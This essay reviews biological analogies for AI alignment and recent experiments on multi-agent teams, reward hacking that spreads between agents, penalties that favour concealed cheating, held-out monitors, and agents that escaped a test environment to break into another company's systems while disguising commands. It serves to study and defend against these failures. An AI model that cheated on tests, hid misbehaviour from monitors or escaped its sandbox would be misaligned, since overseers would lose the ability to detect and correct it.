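Shear does not think shared goals are enough. In an online exchange about Softmax, he said that cells have to be fairly good at staying aligned and an immune system has to step in when they fail. He compared failures of organic alignment to cancer and failures of hierarchical alignment to coups. In his view, an AI that tries to grow without limit until it controls everything has already become cancerous.

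His critic replied that this plan depends on the balance between attack and defence. If attacking is much easier than defending, the immune system will offer little protection and give people a false sense of security. The critic also questioned how much evolution's use of organic alignment proves. Evolution can't design from the top down, so the rarity of top-down designs in nature doesn't show that they work badly.

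Both objections are good, and the biology of cancer strengthens the first. A mutant cell usually needs further mutations and years of growth before it can kill a body, so the body's defences get many chances to stop it. A capable AI system might do serious harm much sooner.

A tumour's adaptations normally die with its host, which gives bodies an advantage that may not carry over to AI. If an AI system found a way to evade a monitor, that method could survive in copies of the system or in text that developers use to train later systems. The system would be more like the transmissible cancer of dogs than an ordinary tumour. This is an inference from how cancers evolve, and it doesn't show that evasion would defeat monitoring, because defenders can also pass on what they learn.

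### Misalignment as goals that are too small

Lyons and colleagues build on Levin's theory that cancer cells have lost contact with the signals that coordinate a body. Their argument has four steps:

1. Every agent has a "cognitive light cone", the size in space and time of the largest goal it can pursue.
2. Losing contact shrinks a cell's goals, so a cancer cell isn't more selfish than other cells but has a smaller "self".
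3. People and companies harm others in a similar way when no signal, such as a price, brings the harm into their decisions. Economists call such effects externalities.
4. AI misalignment is the same kind of failure, so the remedy is to connect AI systems and people through shared signals, not to give AI the right values.

Lyons and colleagues illustrate externalities with two neighbours. Alice's noisy parties are worth $10 to her, but cost Bob $20 in lost sleep. If Bob pays her $15 to stop, each of them is $5 better off. Under the standard economic assumption that rational people always make such deals, no externality would remain. Lyons and colleagues conclude that the theory needs a limit on what an agent can take into account, and propose the cognitive light cone as that limit.

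Lyons and colleagues also propose a market for aligning AI, modelled on a scheme for central banks in which traders buy and sell contracts whose value depends on future economic growth. If the price implies that traders expect too much growth, the bank tightens its policy until the price returns to the target. AI systems could similarly trade contracts on outcomes that people want, and people would use the prices to decide what to change. Lyons and colleagues think an AI would reveal its real expectations in such a market because it would profit from being right.

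The main weakness is that the size of a goal doesn't determine whom the goal benefits. An AI with an enormous cognitive light cone could plan for the whole planet over the next century and still give no weight to people's welfare. It would be far more dangerous than an AI with small goals. Lyons and colleagues recognise that superior intelligences might make plans that people can't predict or regulate, but describing cancer cells as having small selves doesn't help with that problem.

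Bargaining also protects only those who have something to offer. If Bob can spare just $5, Alice keeps holding her parties even though they harm him more than they benefit her. People who had little to offer a highly capable AI would be in Bob's position. The proposed market has a similar problem, because a trader who can influence an outcome doesn't have to predict it honestly, so an AI could bet on a bad outcome and then bring it about.

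Lyons and colleagues are more convincing when they say that alignment depends on the whole system, not just the AI. They argue that if changing a human institution would reduce a conflict more easily than changing the AI, people should change the institution. This is sensible advice even if cancer and noisy parties are different sorts of problem.

### Layered defences

In *Towards Integrated Alignment*, Reis and La Cava (2025) draw on enforcement instead of shared goals. Their premise is that immune systems and computer security both face threats that adapt to defences, and that both survive by combining many kinds of defence. AI developers face such threats too, because some AI systems may deceive the people who test them. Reis and La Cava conclude that developers should also combine methods, especially those that examine a model's behaviour and those that examine its internal activity.

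They take several more specific lessons from immunology:

| In the immune system | What Reis and La Cava recommend for AI |
|---|---|
| Many cell types and antibodies recognise different threats | Use several methods of detection together |
| B cells mutate, and the body selects those that bind best to a new threat | Keep updating methods as new kinds of misalignment appear |
| The body removes or restrains T cells that attack healthy tissue | Turn down detectors that raise too many false alarms |
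| Immune cells help to repair damage | Plan for failures and for restoring normal behaviour |

Reis and La Cava's most useful principle is that developers should not check a model with the same method they used to align it. They compare this mistake to clearing a room of insects under a ceiling light and then inspecting it under the same light. The cleaner catches the insects in view, but both cleaner and inspector miss the ones hiding under the sofa, which an inspector with a torch would find.

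T cells and natural killer cells are a good biological example of this principle, because a tumour cell that hides from most T cells by losing MHC-I exposes itself to natural killer cells.

Ten monitors that each catch half of all misbehaviour will together catch 99.9 per cent of it if each misses cases independently of the others, but only half if they all miss the same cases.

Extra monitors also raise more false alarms, as Reis and La Cava acknowledge. If each of the ten wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless actions, independently of the others, the group flags nearly 10 per cent. Developers then have to review the alarms or make the monitors less sensitive, which can let real misbehaviour through. Bodies face the same trade-off when regulatory T cells hold back an immune attack.

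Reis and La Cava acknowledge that the fields don't match perfectly. Their recommendations depend less on the comparison than it might seem, because computer security provides most of the same lessons and is much closer to AI.

### Could people and AI become one individual?

Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, ask whether growing dependence between people and AI could lead to another major transition. In one possible result, people would provide energy and reproduction while AI handled information (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, 2025). This would be a transition only if natural selection acted on people and AI as a unit (Santa Fe Institute, *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?*, 2025).

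The full argument comes from Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*:

1. Natural selection can act on pairs of partners if the pairs vary, reproduce and pass on their features.
2. Outside conditions can give pairs these properties before the partners have evolved any of their own.
3. A society could create such conditions by requiring everyone to carry an AI device, and by giving each child a copy of the algorithms in the parents' devices.
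4. Selection would then favour pairs that work well together, and the partners would become more dependent on each other.

Rainey supports the second premise with an experiment on two strains of a bacterium that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. Experimenters put mixtures of the two into 60 wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half the mixtures and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose which mixtures to keep at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the mixtures closest to equal numbers of red and green, both strains survived.

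Selection on pairs can therefore preserve a partner that would otherwise be outcompeted. But the experimenters did the selecting, and they needed many rounds. Thirty-five human generations would take nearly 900 years, while AI systems change within months. Rainey thinks such transitions could begin soon. That may be true of the social rules, but not of their evolutionary effects.

In a later paper, Rainey, in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, distinguishes three routes:

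- **AI that persists without reproducing.** Companies retrain and update today's systems, which can change the conditions under which people evolve. This alone does not create a new individual.
- **AI that reproduces and evolves independently.** Its interests could diverge from people's, so a stable partnership would need policing, sanctions or a choice of partners.
- **AI that children inherit from their parents.** The pair itself would then have descendants on which selection could act.

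Businesses might provide a faster route than families. Rainey suggests that a company could store its routines and knowledge in an AI system, and other people could then copy that system to start similar companies. Competition would favour some combinations of business and AI over others, and this need not take a human generation.

Merging with AI wouldn't necessarily be good for people. Rainey points out that the ancestor of the mitochondrion lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus. People could end up in the mitochondrion's position, even though they created AI. Hochberg is less worried, and says in the institute's account that many transitions reduced the parts' autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms of life.

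Stability is a poor measure of how the parts fare, though, since even a healthy body kills billions of its own cells. Shear has said that members of an organically aligned group keep their individual identity, but cells are a bad model for this because most of them give up any chance of leaving descendants in the body's offspring.

Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that an evolutionary individual need not be a single mind. Even if selection acted on people and AI together, they would need further organisation to form a single mind.

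### How far AI systems resemble cells

The squid and its glowing bacteria are in some ways a closer match for AI systems than the cells that Softmax and Lyons and colleagues both use as a model.

| | Cells in a body | Squid and bacteria | People and today's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | Clones, apart from new mutations | None between the partners | None |
| Source of the next generation | The same eggs or sperm | Each partner reproduces separately | People have children, and companies build and copy models |
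| Origin of the checks | Natural selection | Natural selection | Developers, users and governments |

Rainey also argues that people and AI could at most form an egalitarian alliance, in Queller's terms. Mutual dependence would have to limit conflict in such an alliance. Today's AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. That dependence will weaken if AI takes over more of this work, while people's dependence on AI may grow. Dependence on people also restrains an AI system only if the system's goals require what people provide.

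Copies of one model look more like a clone, because a company can run thousands of them with the same weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. But similarity among the copies doesn't make them serve people, just as the close kinship among a Tasmanian devil's tumour cells doesn't help the devil.

Copies of an AI model don't have shared interests merely because they are copies. Hamilton's rule applies to cells because natural selection has favoured genes that leave more copies of themselves. A model's goals depend largely on its training, and it doesn't acquire the goal of spreading its weights just because a company can duplicate them.

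Copies also share their faults. If training gives a model a harmful tendency, every copy has it, so comparing copies would not reveal it. Such a fault resembles an inherited mutation more than a mutation in a single body cell. Reis and La Cava recommend looking for unusual activity, which could still find a copy that changes after release or behaves differently in certain situations. Presumably, though, it would be much less useful against a fault present from the start.

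AI developers' biggest advantage over natural selection is that they can choose their checks. Natural selection has no foresight, and a check can spread only if it benefits its carriers or their relatives. A developer can install a check before anything has gone wrong and keep it even if it catches nothing for years. In the model of the squid, selection weakens the defences once all the bacteria glow. A company could weaken its own defences in a similar way by cutting a monitor that never finds anything. Deliberately testing the monitor on misbehaving systems would show whether it still works, much as a steady supply of dark bacteria keeps the squid's defences useful.

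Natural selection has tested the body's checks on cheating cells in enormous numbers of animals over millions of years, whereas developers have tested their checks on AI systems for a few years at most. A tumour cell also can't anticipate a check and gets past one only if a mutation happens to help, while a capable AI system might be able to work out how a monitor operates and plan around it.

### Which conclusions survive

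The strongest argument from bodies to AI safety is the one for diverse checks, because it doesn't require AI systems to resemble cells. Checks that fail for different reasons catch more tumours, or more misbehaving software, than checks that fail for the same reason.

Softmax's aim also still makes sense, since an AI system that reliably pursued people's interests would need much less supervision. But cells don't show how to achieve it, because cells in a clone start with shared interests, while developers would have to create them in AI through training. Evidence from bodies also can't establish whether control must fail as AI gets smarter, because neither tumour cells nor immune cells make plans. Control may have to fail, but showing this would require evidence from AI.

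The proposal of Lyons and colleagues holds only in a weaker form, in which better signals can reduce conflict between agents that need something from each other but can't replace concern for people's welfare. Rainey's warning applies if selection ever acts on people and AI as a unit, which today's systems don't make possible.

Rainey says that AI lineages that reproduce independently would need policing, sanctions or partner choice. Extending that claim to today's systems is a further inference, but the same reason applies, since people and AI lack the kinship that prevents most conflict in a body. Anyone who models AI safety on the body should therefore expect to need more enforcement than a body does, unless training can create shared interests about as reliably as growing from a single cell does in a body.

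## Trained dispositions and monitoring in AI systems: the evidence

Experiments now give some idea of how well the dispositions that training creates hold up when AI models work together.

Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a published constitution (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*). The aim is to give them a disposition to behave well even without outside checks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's monitors, the people and systems that inspect an AI's actions or reasoning for misbehaviour. It lists four automated layers (probes of a model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and an automated investigation), followed by a human response.

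OpenAI uses trained dispositions and monitoring together. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* combines alignment training with monitoring, closed-off test environments and safeguards that block certain actions. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a model for long tasks failed during internal use in ways that earlier tests had not caught. The company paused access, then improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. *How we measure alignment* (2026) also describes audits that deliberately look for weaknesses. These documents describe OpenAI's methods, but the experiments below are better evidence of what such methods can achieve.

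### Does a team of well-behaved agents behave well?

Companies increasingly run AI models as teams of agents that use tools and work through many steps with little supervision. If every agent is a copy of the same well-behaved model, one might expect the team to behave at least as well as a single copy.

Shen and colleagues tested this on 12 tasks that set a business goal against an ethical one. Ten tasks asked for a consulting proposal, such as a plan to raise a regional bank's profits. They drew on cases in which American federal agencies had taken action against companies. The other two asked for software. One program recommended news articles, and false stories attracted more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

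With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. On the consulting tasks, where ethics scores ran from 1 to 7, single agents averaged 2.92 points more than teams. Part of this gap came from single agents refusing the task more often, which earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. A language model did the scoring, so people also rated 74 proposals without knowing which came from teams and which from single agents. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72.

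The transcripts suggest why. Managing agents split the work into narrow jobs, and agents assigned to tasks such as financial projections rarely considered the ethics of the whole proposal. When other agents raised concerns by email, their colleagues ignored them and left them off later emails. In one software run, an agent that had written a fairly balanced news-ranking algorithm approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation.

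Better training of the individual model sometimes made the team behave better too. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between single agents and teams shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in consulting and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the news task, both improved, but the gap stayed at 0.14. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap, in one case because single agents also scored poorly.

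These failures look more like a birth defect caused by faulty signalling than like cancer, because no agent gained anything at the team's expense.

### Putting one agent in charge of safety

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause of the gap and ways to close it. They used the same two software tasks and five Claude models, with teams of one project manager and eight coders.

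In the sepsis task, the program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the first goal, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. Since no program could meet both goals, the agents had to choose which goal to miss.

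The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams using Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two models. But in the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A model's behaviour working alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave, and a small gap on one task doesn't guarantee a small gap on another.

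The researchers' main explanation is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they less often discovered that it missed patients. When they did, they were less likely to try to fix it. The table gives the estimated improvement over an ordinary team in the sepsis task, before and after adjusting for these three behaviours.

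| Arrangement | More sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | After allowing for testing, discovery and attempted fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 (could be chance) | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, with responsibility for the whole program and authority to change any file. The benefit of having one almost disappears in the last column, which suggests that the lead helped mainly by testing the program and fixing what was wrong. The project manager's document of safety requirements seems instead to have made each coder more cautious. Using both the lead and the document was the most reliable remedy. In the news task, teams with both came within a few points of a single agent for every model except Opus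 4.6, whose teams were still 8 points behind.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not reliably close it either.

The evidence for these remedies is stronger than the evidence for the explanation. The evidence for the remedies comes from direct comparisons, with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement. For the explanation, another model recorded which behaviours occurred in the transcripts, and it already had access to the outcome of each run. In the news task, those behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one of the five models.

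The safety lead had the same weights as its colleagues, so its new role didn't give it a better character. Every coder presumably had the disposition to protect patients, but most acted as if protecting them were outside their job.

### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that AI agents broke explicit rules. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the test and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

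When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's code, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 single agents that received this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that didn't.

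Ninety-four per cent of the agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted in the record cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

In one experiment, catching nearly every cheat did not stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. The rejected code remained visible and showed them how to pass the test. When an immune cell kills a tumour cell, it also stops it from producing descendants, but agents could still copy a rejected cheat. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might work better, but Vaid has not tested this.

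Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early, before the system had accepted a cheat. After one chat message that named the faulty test and the rule, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82 per cent when the system had already accepted it. In another experiment without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when the record contained a single cheat. That number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two warnings.

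Vaid also planted one cheat in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Over three rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent when the honest agents Vaid had planted stayed silent, but reached only 12 per cent when they posted warnings. However, none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem.

The cheating did carry over within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. The cheating spread more like an infection than a tumour, because it passed through what agents could read while the models' weights never changed.

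One model, Claude Opus 5.5, resisted completely, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This is good evidence that a disposition can survive bad examples that lead other models to cheat. The result may not apply to other tasks or models, because Vaid tested only programming tasks and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

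### When a penalty favours hidden cheating

A developer who catches a model cheating can penalise the cheating in training, but the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg thinks this can backfire. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) draws an analogy with immunoediting, in which immune attack leaves behind the tumour cells it fails to recognise. Penalising detected cheating might similarly leave behind the cheating that a monitor fails to detect.

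His model concerns reinforcement learning, in which an AI agent tries many behaviours and training adjusts its weights to favour those that earn a reward. On each task, the agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way or report that the task is unsolvable. Cheating counts as concealed if the monitor detects it less often than open cheating, whatever the reason.

Suppose a task has no honest solution and passing its test earns a reward of 1. Cheating subtracts 0.05 from the agent's payoff, and concealing it subtracts another 0.05. The monitor detects 90 per cent of open cheating and 30 per cent of concealed cheating. The table shows the average payoff of each behaviour under different developer responses.

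| Behaviour | No response | No reward if the monitor detects cheating | No reward for any cheating | Penalty for detected cheating, and 0.80 for an honest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating openly | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cheating in a concealed way | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| Giving up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reporting that the task is unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

Before the developer responds, open cheating gets the highest reward because concealment only lowers it. Under the penalty, concealed cheating gets a reward of 1 − 0.3 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.60, far more than the alternatives, so training favours it.

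In general, let *D* be the chance of detecting open cheating, *d* the chance of detecting concealed cheating, *k* the cost of cheating and *c* the extra cost of concealment. The penalty makes concealed cheating pay more than open cheating if

*D* − *d* > *c*

and concealed cheating then pays less than giving up only if

*d* > 1 − *k* − *c*

In the example, the monitor would have to detect more than 90 per cent of concealed cheating instead of 30 per cent. A fine on top of the lost reward could also work, but it would have to be more than twice the reward. To set the fine correctly, the developer would need to know how much concealed cheating the monitor misses, and couldn't learn that from the monitor's own reports.

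The penalty works better on tasks that the agent can solve. If the effort of honest work lowers the payoff from success by 0.2, to 0.8, an agent certain it can solve a task does better by working honestly than by concealing cheating, which yields 0.60. An agent that thinks there is a chance *w* that the task is unsolvable expects 0.8 × (1 − *w*) from honest work, which is less than 0.60 once *w* exceeds 0.25. An uncertain agent may therefore also cheat on tasks it could have solved.

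Unsolvable tasks are common enough to matter. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to look for solutions. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and Hochberg reports that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on a shared message board. Agents also disguised some of their commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that investigators examined. Hochberg points out that this doesn't show they learned to do so from being trained against a monitor.

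### Removing the reward and paying for honesty

The most reliable remedy in the model is to remove the reward for all cheating, detected or not. A developer could do this by repairing the faulty test, or by scoring code on tests the agent never sees. Concealed cheating then yields −0.10 in the example, less than giving up, so concealment has no advantage. The shedding of gut cells similarly removes the benefit of cheating. Developers can repair only the flaws they know about, so repairs guided by a monitor may still leave rewards for cheating that the monitor misses.

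Another remedy is to reward an agent for reporting that a task is unsolvable. The reward has to exceed what the agent gains from concealed cheating, and the developer has to check some of the reports so that agents don't call difficult tasks impossible. In the example, where the reward is 0.80 and honest work reduces the agent's return by 0.2, checking a third of reports gives the best result. The agent then works honestly on tasks with less than a 25 per cent chance of being unsolvable and reports the rest.

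Stricter checking can encourage cheating. If the developer checks half of all reports, an agent that is unsure about a task risks earning nothing for an honest mistake, and concealed cheating becomes its best choice when the task has a 25 to 50 per cent chance of being unsolvable. Checking only a tenth of reports leads to too many reports, because the agent then reports any task with more than about a 9 per cent chance of being unsolvable.

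The order in which a developer introduces these measures may matter too. In simulations of a small neural network, Hochberg found that concealed cheating persisted in 50 of 100 runs when the reward for reports and the penalty were introduced together. When the reward came first, 98 of 100 runs ended with honest reports.

OpenAI has adopted parts of this approach. Hochberg reports that its expanded grading system rewards models for correctly identifying a broken task, and that the company leaves training rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a model's behaviour. OpenAI says that changing the rewards could teach models to hide misbehaviour. But if its task graders lower the reward when they detect misbehaviour, they impose the kind of penalty Hochberg warns about.

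### Keeping one monitor out of training

A developer also needs to know whether a penalty has removed cheating or only hidden it. Suppose agents cheat openly in 20 per cent of tasks before a penalty is introduced and covertly in 20 per cent afterwards. At the detection rates in the example, the monitor used in training would flag 18 per cent of tasks before the penalty and 6 per cent after it. Detected cheating would fall by two-thirds even though agents were cheating as often as before.

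Hochberg suggests comparing this monitor with another that is not used in training or in choosing which version of the model to release. If the independent monitor detects 90 per cent of open cheating and 70 per cent of concealed cheating, its flag rate falls only from 18 to 14 per cent. The two monitors' flag rates afterwards differ by 8 points, which is a sign of concealed cheating.

The test fails if the same thing hides cheating from both monitors, or if agents can tell when someone is checking them. It can also raise a false alarm if the monitors differ in how often they flag honest work. The independent monitor should therefore use different evidence from the first monitor's, and the developer has to measure its error rates separately.

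A penalty can also appear to work for a while because concealed cheating is rare at first. In the basic model, the time concealed cheating takes to overtake open cheating is proportional to the logarithm of the initial ratio between them, so it takes only twice as long when open cheating starts out 10,000 times as common as when it starts out 100 times as common. In some of the neural-network simulations, the delay grew much faster as the starting level of concealed cheating was lowered, and in some runs very rare concealed cheating never spread.

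### How far training resembles natural selection

Reinforcement learning has the basic elements of natural selection, because behaviours vary and training can make the ones that receive more reward more common. Simple versions follow the same equation that biologists use for competing types in a population. Developers also select among whole models. Meta, for example, privately tested 27 variants on a public ranking site before it released Llama 4.

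But a model has no genes and doesn't reproduce. Its behaviours also share the same weights, so changing one can alter others, while separate cell lineages can evolve separately. The most worrying difference is that mutations arise regardless of whether they help the cell, whereas training usually moves the weights in whatever direction increases the expected reward. A penalty can therefore help create concealed cheating as well as favour it once it exists.

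The comparison with immunoediting is therefore useful as a warning, but not for predicting how often concealment will occur. In experiments, some AI systems learned to hide their misbehaviour from a detector, while others stopped misbehaving. Nobody has measured the model's costs and detection rates during the training of a real system, or tested the prediction that concealment depends on an agent's confidence. The model also has only one agent, so it leaves out plans that several agents divide into harmless-looking steps.

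The argument applies only to responses that change a model's weights. Blocking an agent's action or isolating it from the internet does not by itself train the model to hide anything. OpenAI's monitors can therefore alert people to misbehaviour without favouring models that hide it, as long as nobody uses the monitors' findings to train or choose models.

### Preventing misbehaviour through structure

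Developers can also limit what an agent is able to do, whatever its disposition. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) applies this idea to a system of AI agents that write documents. One agent drafts the text, and another compares it with the sources. A third judges the argument without seeing the sources, so that knowing the evidence exists can't make a weak explanation seem convincing. It has no tool for opening the source files, so it can't read them even if another agent asks it to. Like a plant's cell walls, this restriction works without having to detect misbehaviour.

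Waites reports on 474 writing tasks. The agent that checked sources found unsupported claims in 52 per cent of the 733 documents it examined. One task was to summarise the themes of a body of research from a list of search results, which did not contain enough information. The first draft contained invented themes, and the checker rejected both it and the second. The third only listed the publications and scored 28 out of 100. In the fourth, the model refused to invent a summary and suggested alternatives, and this draft scored 85. As with Hochberg's reward for reports, an honest refusal had become the best option, though here the feedback changed the drafts and not the model's weights.

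The study shows that such a system can work, but not how much the restrictions contribute. It had no comparison group and used only one family of models, and the system itself drafted the paper under human direction. Coin tosses would also split the documents almost evenly between accepted and rejected, so the split does not support Waites's view that the checker was discriminating properly. Some of the average 25-point rise in scores between first and final drafts was built in, because the same agent gave the scores and the feedback, and drafts normally had to reach 85 before the process ended. Comparing a sentence with a source is also easier than judging whether a whole program is safe, which reviewers in the teams that Srinivasan and colleagues tested often failed to do.
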